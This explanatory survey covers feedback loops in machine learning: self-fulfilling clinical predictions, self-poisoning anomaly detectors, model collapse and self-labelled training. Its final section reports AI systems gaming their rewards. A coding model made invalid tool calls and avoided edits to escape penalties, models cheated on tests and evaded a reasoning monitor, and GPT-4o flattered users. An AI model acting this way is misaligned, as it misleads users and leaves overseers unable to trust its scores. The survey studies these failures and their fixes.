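The stable signal q does not depend on the model. On a video site, it could be the quality of each video. The deployed prediction is f, and k is the strength of its influence on the outcome. For instance, predictions can influence watch time if the site displays videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently. The coin example has this form, with k = 0.2, if we measure everything relative to 1/2.

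Retraining with squared loss replaces f by c·q + k·f. If k is 1 or more, the predictions never settle. Hardt adds a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, which divides each new model by 1 + δ. For any positive k, a penalty above k − 1 makes retraining converge to

c/(1 + δ − k) · q.

The final predictions are proportional to the stable signal, no matter how strong the model's influence is. They rank the videos correctly by quality, but the predicted watch times may be far off.

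A site that needs only a ranking can instead rescale each new model to a fixed size before deploying it. The misalignment between the model and the stable signal is measured by the tangent of half the angle between them. If influence is positive, each round multiplies this tangent by at most k/(c + k). In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, so the factor is 0.9 and 22 rounds are enough to reduce the misalignment tenfold. That would take about three weeks for a news site that retrains daily, and about two decades for a lender that waits a year for each batch of repayments.

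The ranking result requires the influence k to be the same for every item. If two videos have the same stable part but influences of 0.5 and 0.8, unpenalised retraining settles on predictions of 2 and 5 times that part. A lender's model would similarly exaggerate differences between borrowers if a high interest rate hurt some of them more than others. Hardt also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, which isn't true for a lender with a strict cut-off. Retraining also preserves stable signals that may be false, such as one district always reporting less crime than another.

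### Clinical models that defeat or confirm themselves

Hospitals use predictions to change outcomes, so performativity is often the purpose of a clinical model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond to its warnings with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop in blood pressure. The records then contain high-risk patients who stayed well, so the model seems to overestimate risk. A model retrained on these records may give similar patients a lower risk and fail to trigger the treatment that protected the earlier patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same pattern for models of hospital readmission, where a warning leads to preventive care.

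Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated extra treatment for patients flagged by a published model that runs on electronic health records. Some of these patients then avoided the predicted event, so the model's measured performance fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though the model had not changed. In a further simulation, when the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, the measured sensitivity (the share of events that the model flags) was off by about 40% and the positive predictive value (the share of alerts followed by an event) was off by about 65%.

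One correction estimates how many events the treatment prevented and adds them to the events observed. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients and 30 of those 100 deteriorate. If a separate analysis shows that the additional treatment prevented 20 events, the corrected positive predictive value is 50%. The method recovered the true performance in simulation, but it needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. In hospital records, clinicians choose whom to treat, and an unrecorded reason for their choice would bias that estimate. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts.

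The opposite loop begins when a poor prognosis leads clinicians to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital's rule reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several such cases, retraining lowers the predicted survival to 0%, and improvements in ECMO that could have saved later patients never show up in the data.

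*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. The patient's death then matches the prediction even if the patient could have recovered, so it hides the error. If doctors withdrew life support from every patient a model predicted would die, none of its predictions of death would appear false.

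### False alarms that become true labels

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this second loop over repeated model updates. They used data from 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, in which about 10% of patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it, they changed the patient's label from survived to died. A wrong prediction of survival left the label unchanged, because they assumed the patient would die even with treatment.

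The false positive rate is the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death. Adam and colleagues started it at 0.2 and adjusted the model's threshold after each update to keep it there. But the rate kept climbing on held-out patients with their original labels, because the adjustment relied on records in which earlier false alarms already counted as correct predictions.

For a logistic regression, the AUC stayed stable throughout. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives, so it depends only on the order of the predicted risks. The feedback raised those risks but left their order roughly intact. Other forms of this loop can lower the AUC. A random forest refitted each year under feedback had a lower AUC than one left unchanged since 1997, although yearly refitting had been clearly better without feedback.

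How fast the false positive rate rose also depended on the data used in each update. It rose fastest when updates used only the newest batch, and nearly as fast when the model was refitted on the past year alone. Earlier research had recommended refitting on the past year because it adapts quickly when a hospital changes its record system. The rate rose slowest when updates included the original training data, which predated the model's influence.

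Clinicians' scepticism also slowed the loop. The false positive rate rose less when they followed the model in only 50–90% of cases than when they always followed it. Adam and colleagues also tried reducing trust as the model's false positive rate on the original training data rose. This helped one type of model but not another, whose rising threshold made it look better on the original data while it got worse on new patients.

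The most effective repair was to drop every new record for which the model had predicted death. This worked almost as well as removing only the corrupted labels, which no hospital could identify in practice. Dropping only low-confidence predictions worked worse than dropping a similar number of deaths at random. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis because, in it, every false alarm that a clinician trusted was fatal. The study shows how the loop can unfold and which measurements might miss it, but it doesn't estimate how many patients such models have harmed.

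### Accurate models that harm patients

Harm can occur without any retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a hospital deploys a model once and then checks its accuracy. In the paper's example, a centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis. Fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

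Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. Without it, only 20% of the fast group do. If the fast group stops receiving radiotherapy after the model is deployed, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the fast group's earlier deaths widen the survival gap between the groups.

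van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC signals harm. They assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, and the AUC rises if the outcomes of the two groups move further apart.

| The model selects for treatment | Policy before deployment | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
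|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | harm | benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat no one | benefit | harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | Treat everyone | benefit | harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | Treat no one | harm | benefit |

A hospital that judged its model by the AUC alone would therefore keep a harmful policy or abandon a good one in half of these situations. In numerical experiments with treatments that helped on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. These policies occurred even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in how the groups responded.

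Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, it has changed treatment either for nobody or only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Such a model is useless for deciding whom to treat. The coin example is consistent with this result, since the stable model with θ = 0.25 is calibrated on the data it produces but would have been miscalibrated on the data from before deployment, where the best value was 0.2.

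The theory covers only simple cases, and real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking models that hospitals have already deployed without proper evaluation. For new models, they favour ones that predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. These need data from randomised trials, or records with every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

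### Detecting performativity with random changes

A model's performance can shift because the model affects outcomes or because the world has changed for other reasons. If nothing else changes, successive versions of the model are enough to measure the model's effect on outcomes. In the coin example, the first three values of θ are 0, 0.2 and 0.24. The second step is a fifth of the first, so the performative effect is 0.2. Hardt proved that this calculation works for his model of retraining, given enough data and a constant environment. A recession between two versions of a scorecard would make the result unreliable.

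Randomisation removes this weakness. In 2014, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, proposed adding a small random number to each prediction before a system uses it. Nothing else in the world depends on that number. If the model's next prediction for the same case is higher where the added number was higher, the earlier prediction must have influenced the data. In the simplest version, the strength of the feedback is

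covariance(next prediction, added noise) / variance(added noise).

The operator doesn't need to know how the influence travels, which helps at a company where many models feed into one another.

Wager and colleagues tried the method on a search engine's classifier, using about 100,000 logged records. They simulated feedback with half a dozen rules, such as increasing a feature in the next period if the current prediction was high, and ran the rules for five periods without perturbing live search results. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, enough to move a 50% prediction to about 52.5%. The method recovered the general shape of the simulated feedback, including a jump, although the rules did not fit its assumptions exactly.

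Smaller noise disturbs users less but requires more data. The standard error of the estimate is roughly s/(σ√n), where σ is the size of the noise, n is the number of cases and s is the natural variation in the next predictions. With s = 1, σ = 0.1 and 50,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.045, so an operator could clearly detect a feedback strength of 0.2 but not one of 0.05. Halving the noise quadruples the number of cases needed. An operator can recover some precision by first subtracting the part of the next prediction that the current one explains.

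Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, test for performativity before anyone trains or deploys a model. They assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 at random, let people act on it and compare the outcomes of the two groups. If r₀ and r₁ are the shares of positive outcomes, the number of cases needed in each group at the usual 5% significance level is

N = 3.841 · [2(r₀ + r₁) − (r₀ + r₁)²] / [2(r₀ − r₁)²].

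The formula gives about 190 cases per group for outcome rates of 50% and 60%, and about 19,200 for 50% and 51%. In the paper's simulations, even 10,000 per group could not reliably reveal very small effects. At the sizes the formula gives, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss it about half the time. A careful operator would plan for roughly twice as many cases. The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone alike. If a high-risk label helped some patients and harmed others equally, the two effects would cancel out.

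Predictions can also change which cases arrive next, as when spammers adapt to a filter. To detect this, *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) divides the cases into regions and gives every case in a region the same forced prediction, which it switches at regular intervals. If a kind of case becomes more or less common in step with the switches, the predictions are the likely cause. In simulations without this effect, the method raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, although each statistical test used a 1% threshold. It also became less sensitive as the deployed model handled a larger share of the cases, so the operator has to make some decisions without the model.

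Randomisation is easier to use in a search engine than in a hospital. Adam and colleagues argue that clinicians would not accept randomised predictions, because two similar patients could get different ones. Withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients would also reveal its effect, but Ansari and colleagues warn that doing so could put those patients at risk once the model is part of standard care.

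van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some hospitals or teams get the model and others don't. Such a trial compares patients' outcomes directly and doesn't depend on the AUC or calibration. As Balcarcel and colleagues note, it can take several years, by which time the model may need recalibrating and testing again.

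## What goes wrong when a system chooses or labels its own training data?

Under self-admission, a system's current state decides which new items or labels enter its own training set or memory, so one mistake can serve as evidence for the next. In the loops described so far, outcomes such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient survived came from outside the system, even if its decisions had selected or altered them.

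### How a store fills with its own mistakes

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, analysed this process in detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs. An insurer might use one to catch scans that its document-reading software can't handle. The detector scores each input by how unusual it looks. Some adaptive versions also store the most unusual-looking inputs from every batch as anomalies, and give later inputs higher scores if they resemble a stored one. Nobody checks whether the stored inputs really are anomalies.

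The impurity of the store, ρ, is the share of its items that the detector admitted wrongly, which in this case means ordinary inputs. Suppose the store holds 100 items, 10 of them ordinary, and the detector adds 10 more, 4 of them ordinary. Impurity rises from 10% to 14/110, or 12.7%. In general, let k be the number of new items, w the number of wrong ones among them, and n the size of the store afterwards. The store held ρ(n − k) wrong items before and holds ρ(n − k) + w now. Dividing by n gives

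new ρ = ρ + (k/n) · (w/k − ρ).

Impurity therefore moves towards w/k, the error rate of the new admissions, in steps that get smaller as the store grows.

That error rate itself rises with impurity, because an ordinary input in the store raises the scores of similar ordinary inputs. Balachandran found that a straight line, a + bρ, describes the relationship well. Here a is the error rate when the store is clean, and b is the strength of the feedback. Impurity stops changing when a + bρ = ρ, so it settles at

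ρ* = a/(1 − b).

With a = 0.02, impurity settles at 0.02 without feedback, at 0.04 if b = 0.5 and at 0.40 if b = 0.95. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.95, impurity reaches 1, meaning the whole store is wrong. This also happens for any a above zero if b is 1 or more. Balachandran proved these results by treating the store as a generalised version of the policing urn. An operator who tests the detector with a clean store measures only a, and might not worry about the difference between 2% and 5%.

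### Why rare anomalies are the worst case

Balachandran ran these detectors in 96 settings covering images, text and scanned documents. Anomalies made up between 1% and 50% of the inputs and arrived either at random or in bursts. The fitted slope b was between 0.93 and 0.96 in every setting, and a was about 0.05 overall, so the formula predicts that almost all of the store's entries will be wrong. The measured impurity did exceed 0.9 in bursty streams with at most 10% anomalies.

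In those streams, adaptation lowered the detector's AUC for ranking anomalies above ordinary inputs by 0.163 on average. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114. When anomalies were 1% of the inputs and came in bursts, adaptation did harm in all 96 settings. The false alarm rate fell towards zero because the detector flagged almost nothing, so an operator who watched only that rate would have seen an improvement.

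Rare anomalies cause the most damage because these detectors admit a fixed fraction of every batch. If anomalies come in bursts, most batches contain none, and the detector fills its quota with ordinary inputs. Balachandran also fitted the line separately for each share of anomalies, and the last column shows the results of applying the formula to those fits.

| Anomalies among the inputs | a | b | Impurity implied by a/(1 − b) |
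|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

When only 1% of inputs are anomalies, a detector that admits the top tenth will be wrong at least nine times in ten, however good its scores are. Nearly all admissions are therefore wrong even when the store is clean, and feedback adds almost no further error. Feedback matters more when anomalies are common. At 50%, it turns an error rate of 2% into an impurity of 20%. The quota therefore contributed more than self-reinforcement to the worst collapses in the experiment. Balachandran likewise attributes the overall slope of about 0.95 to the admission rule, not to the models that process the inputs.

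Other results fit this explanation. In a test on 12 settings, raising the quota from 5% to 50% of each batch increased the average AUC loss from 0.08 to 0.37. Detectors that instead stored inputs they judged to be ordinary lost only 0.026, because most inputs were ordinary.

### Judging new items against a frozen reference

Balachandran proposes a gate that doesn't use the store. The operator sets aside a reserve of ordinary inputs and leaves it unchanged. The gate scores each new input with the original scorer and compares the result with the reserve's scores. In the experiments, the reserve held 1,500 inputs, and a new input could enter the store only if it scored as more unusual than about 99.4% of them. The gate has no quota, so a batch without anomalies may add nothing. Mistakes already in the store can't affect what enters next, so b is effectively zero.

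The reference matters because it lies outside the loop. The clinical simulations by Adam and colleagues are consistent with this, since false alarms rose most slowly when each update included data from before the model was deployed.

A low average error rate per batch would not be enough to keep the store's impurity low. Suppose a gate guarantees that, on average, at most 10% of a batch's admissions are wrong, counting a batch with no admissions as error-free. During a long period without anomalies, the gate could admit nothing from nine batches and one ordinary input from the tenth. Its average error rate would be 10%, but every item it had stored would be wrong. The frozen reference also limits wrong admissions, to about 0.62 per batch of 64 in the experiments, whatever the store contains, but impurity stays low only if true anomalies enter faster than that.

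With the gate, impurity never exceeded 0.111 in the main experiments, and false alarms averaged 5.6%, below the permitted 10%. Balachandran proved that the limit on wrong admissions holds even against an attacker who knows the code and the reserve, as long as ordinary inputs still resemble the reserve. When a simulated attacker disguised anomalies as ordinary inputs, the store stayed clean, but the detector caught only 0.4% of anomalies, down from 61.5%.

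The gate kept the store clean and made adaptation safe, but in these settings the gated detector usually caught fewer anomalies than a detector with no store. It split its permitted false alarms equally between the original scorer and a second test based on the store. A detector that used the whole allowance for the original scorer typically caught 11 percentage points more of the anomalies.

### Drift and contamination look the same without labels

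A frozen reference can go out of date. In Balachandran's experiments, a threshold that should have given 10% false alarms gave 19.4%, because ordinary inputs at test time differed from those in the training data. The gate avoided this problem because its reserve came from the test-time data. A real operator would need a supply of recent inputs that someone had confirmed to be ordinary.

It would be cheaper to update the threshold from unlabelled inputs, but Balachandran proved that this has an unavoidable cost. Suppose 10% of ordinary inputs used to score above the threshold, and now 14.5% of all inputs do. One explanation is drift, in which there are no anomalies but ordinary inputs have changed. The other is contamination, in which ordinary inputs are the same as before but 5% of the stream consists of anomalies that all score above the threshold. That gives

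0.95 · 10% + 5% = 14.5%.

If the anomalies' scores also have the same distribution as those of the ordinary inputs above the threshold, the two explanations predict exactly the same scores. Without labels, no procedure can then tell which explanation is correct, so any procedure must behave the same way in both cases.

To keep false alarms at 10% under drift, the procedure can flag only 10 of every 14.5 inputs above the old threshold, or 69%. Under contamination, it would therefore catch at most 69% of the anomalies, whereas someone with labels could catch them all. For a false alarm limit α and a share of anomalies π, the ceiling is

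α / (π + α(1 − π)).

The ceiling falls to 53% when a tenth of the inputs are anomalies, and more unlabelled data would not raise it. It limits what a procedure can guarantee, but real anomalies may be easier to recognise than those in the proof. Balachandran's method for adjusting the threshold without labels kept false alarms within the limit in all 1,695 cases tested, but it typically caught only about two thirds as many anomalies as a threshold set with labelled data.

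### Models that label data for their successors

Self-admission can also happen through the internet. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) consider a model that suggests tags for photographs. Some people accept its tags when they post their pictures, and the developer later collects those tagged pictures to train the next version.

Suppose a dataset contains photographs of women in health care whose appearance doesn't show whether they are doctors or nurses, and 67% of the photographs are tagged "nurse". The most accurate classifier tags every new photograph like these as "nurse". If it doubles the number of such photographs in the dataset, the share tagged "nurse" rises to 83%. A model that assigns tags at random in the original proportions is less accurate but keeps the share at 67%.

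Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far such a bias can grow. In each round, people add m labelled examples and the model adds k. If a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, the total shift never exceeds

δ · (m + k)/m.

When the model supplies half of the new labels, the shift can reach 2δ, and when it supplies nine-tenths, the shift can reach 10δ. This matches the amplification in Balachandran's formula, 1/(1 − b), where b is the model's share of the new labels.

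In experiments, an image classifier stayed within the limit, while gender bias grew rapidly in a model that labelled who was doing what in a picture. Language models became more toxic and repetitive over successive rounds, especially when they searched for the most probable continuation instead of sampling one. Retraining classifiers on the growing dataset made them both more accurate and more biased, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have approved each update.

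### Model collapse and the reply to it

Generative models can produce both the inputs and the labels used to train later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the degeneration that occurs when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output. The models first lose information about rare events and later converge on a distribution that looks little like the original. The causes are finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and imperfect training procedures.

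When a model learns from a finite sample of an earlier model's output, chance alone can eliminate rare words. Suppose a word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the next model learns word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the sample misses the word is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. If it does, the next model gives the word a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the time until such a model loses a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

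Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. The ninth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval church-building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most such experiments discarded old data at every step, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They compared the two cases for a sequence of linear regressions. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, it is

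1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first in one case and 1.63 times in the other. The difference arises because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error.

Their experiments mostly agreed. Language models with up to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, got worse when synthetic stories replaced the old data but not when they were added to it. The amount of data did not explain the difference, since models still got worse when the new, entirely synthetic datasets were as large as the accumulated ones. Models that generated images of faces slowly got worse even when data accumulated, and they stopped producing details such as glasses.

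Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, an error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare cases. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the accumulation study, conclude that the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as discarding all old data, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Rare cases can be lost even when the average error stays bounded.

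Existing errors can also persist even when the total error is bounded. Hardt examined this for language models, assuming unlimited data and perfect fitting. If a fifth of each training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, each round removes a fifth of the remaining error, and less than a tenth is left after 11 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all earlier data and adds new data in the same proportions, the old data dilutes new errors but also makes existing ones fade much more slowly. The error after t rounds is then roughly proportional to t^(−0.2), so reducing it to a tenth of that level takes about 100,000t rounds in total.

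### Synthetic data and self-made labels in 2026

Developers now use synthetic data deliberately. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, notes that many recent major models were trained on text that other models had rephrased. PleIAs generated almost 80 billion tokens (word fragments) of questions, reasoning and answers from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and used them to train small models. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this data scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs with the same computing power.

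This result shows that synthetic text can be excellent training data, but it doesn't refute the theory of collapse, because PleIAs based the corpus on articles that people had written and did not train a further generation on the new models' output. Prompting one large model with varying instructions produced a narrow range of questions, so PleIAs randomly varied their type, difficulty, style and language.

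The debate has therefore moved from whether synthetic data are harmful to how to keep them grounded in reality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on language models that act as agents, describes continued use of real human data as the standard safeguard. Developers also need to check individual skills as well as average scores, because *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that accumulated synthetic data can strengthen skills a model already has while weakening its poor ones.

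The frozen reference principle also applies to filtering synthetic data, which helps only if the filter is independent of the model. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), code models repeatedly generated programs and trained on 5,000 selected ones. Fixed criteria independent of the model slowed model collapse. When the model judged its own programs, the filter could become self-confirming, and the paper proves that this is equivalent to having no filter if the model accepts what it generates.

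A system's own output can also narrow its answers without any retraining. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) gave language models questions and web pages to consult, turned some of the answers into articles, and gave the models those articles in later rounds. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the models came to give essentially the same answer every time. A single self-written article could start the process, because the models cited their own writing more often than other pages of similar quality. When asked about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, a model at first named different people each time, but after five rounds it always named the same ones. Repeat runs of the simulation settled on different names. Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing firm Graphite, did not simulate people continuing to publish new pages, which would probably slow the process.

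A model labels its own training data most directly in reinforcement learning on problems without known answers. The model attempts each problem many times, and the training procedure treats its most common answer as correct. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this way on mathematics. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The model had learned to answer "1" to almost every problem, which was correct for about 2.4% of them.

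Training a model on its own labels doesn't always fail. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that rewards from majority votes track those from verified answers, but says it "remains unsettled" when label-free training works. The initial quality of the votes seems to matter. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained on hard competition problems where its most common answers were nearly always wrong. Its answers became more consistent, and its accuracy fell to zero. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews several safeguards, such as discarding uncertain votes, and notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

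A few labels from outside the system can help a great deal. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identified wrong self-made labels as the main cause of collapse and corrected a limited number of them, choosing those that most distorted training. Training on the corrected labels alone still produced large gains.

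## What goes wrong when a policy can influence how it is scored?

The software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this cycle and two ways the model raised its score without doing better work. Composer influenced its score by affecting which cases reached the scoring rule, whereas the models in the previous section labeled their own data.

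Cursor's software records how people respond to the current version and converts their responses into rewards, which are numbers that are higher for better results. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Cursor tests the new version and releases it if there is no significant regression. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the version in training. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

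Developers usually train coding models in simulations, which reproduce a computer well but its user poorly. Training on live use avoids that problem. In a randomised A/B test, live training increased the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut response times by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how much users gained.

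### Why dropping failures produces more of them

Cursor's model Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never earned a negative reward.

| What the model does | Reward if Cursor drops invalid calls | Reward if invalid calls count as failures |
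|---|---|---|
| Makes a valid attempt and succeeds | +1 | +1 |
| Makes a valid attempt and fails | −1 | −1 |
| Makes an invalid tool call | none, equivalent to 0 | −1 |
| Asks a clarifying question | 0 | 0 |

If a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and invalid calls are dropped from the training data, then valid attempts earn −0.6 on average on a task that the model solves 20% of the time. Training therefore makes valid attempts less likely and invalid calls more likely. This happens on every task that the model solves less than 50% of the time. Many training methods first subtract the average reward, so dropping a record has the same effect as giving it the average reward. If that average is +0.4, the threshold rises to 70%.

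The recorded success rate then rises as the model gets worse. Suppose the model solves 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and users submit equal numbers of each. If it attempts everything, it solves 55% of the tasks. If it makes an invalid call on every hard task, and those tasks are dropped from the records, it solves only 45% of all tasks but its recorded success rate is 90%.

Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures, but that does not address clarifying questions (the last row of the table). Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write carried no penalty, so it began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made it better to stop asking. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the change through monitoring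 and adjusted the reward function.

Dropping records can also help, depending on the reward they would have earned. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 256 programming tasks with tests that it could cheat. Without countermeasures, the model cheated on 36.9% of its attempts during training. Ignoring each attempt that a detector flagged cut this to 0.23%, because those attempts would have earned full reward. Removing the whole task after a flagged attempt left only 5 of the 256 tasks, and the model cheated on 44.6% of attempts, more than with no countermeasures.

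Lu and colleagues also tried penalising attempts that a monitor model flagged as suspicious after reading the trained model's reasoning and code. Cheating reached 39.6%, and the monitor eventually caught fewer than 1% of the cheats. Penalties based on how the code ran held cheating to 0.14%. Repairing the faulty tests during training gave the lowest rate of cheating, 0.06%, and the best results on new tasks.

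### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want to get something done and are "less forgiving". Each attempted cheat then alerts developers to a flaw.

The argument holds if the reward captures what users want, and if users can see the fault and dislike it. Composer's clarifying questions already cast doubt on it, since Cursor says it found the problem through monitoring, not complaints. One of the published measures, the share of edits that stay in the code, might even have improved in the meantime, because a model that avoids risky edits will probably have a larger share of them kept.

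The argument is weaker still if users like the fault, as many did with a version of ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

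The ratings were only one of the changes in the update, which also altered the use of memory and added fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that, in combination, each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it reports no experiment that separates their effects.

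The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. In an A/B test, OpenAI compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users. If people rate flattery highly, flattery raises both the training reward and the test result. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it required before release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

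By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Wide use had exposed within days a problem that the tests missed, and this partly supports Cursor's argument. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a model on Composer's schedule could have gone through 14 more updates in three days.

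### How preference training amplifies agreement

A slight preference for agreement among raters can produce a strongly sycophantic model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual form of preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training moves the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. In the idealised version, the probability of an answer y becomes proportional to

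(original probability of y) · e^(βr(y)),

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. Agreement with a user's false claim then increases exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. If training is weak, it is enough to compare their average rewards.

Suppose a model originally agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing answers are equally popular, and so are all correcting ones, then

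new odds of agreeing = old odds · (0.6/0.4)^β.

With the same rater preference, the model agrees with the claim 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 5. This amplification could not happen if the model never agreed with the claim to begin with.

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The answers that agreed had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

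They also derived the smallest correction that stops the increase, a penalty subtracted from the reward for agreeing answers. In the example above, a penalty of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, keeps agreement at 30%. A developer would need a reliable detector of agreement to apply it, because training against a faulty one would give the model another score to exploit.

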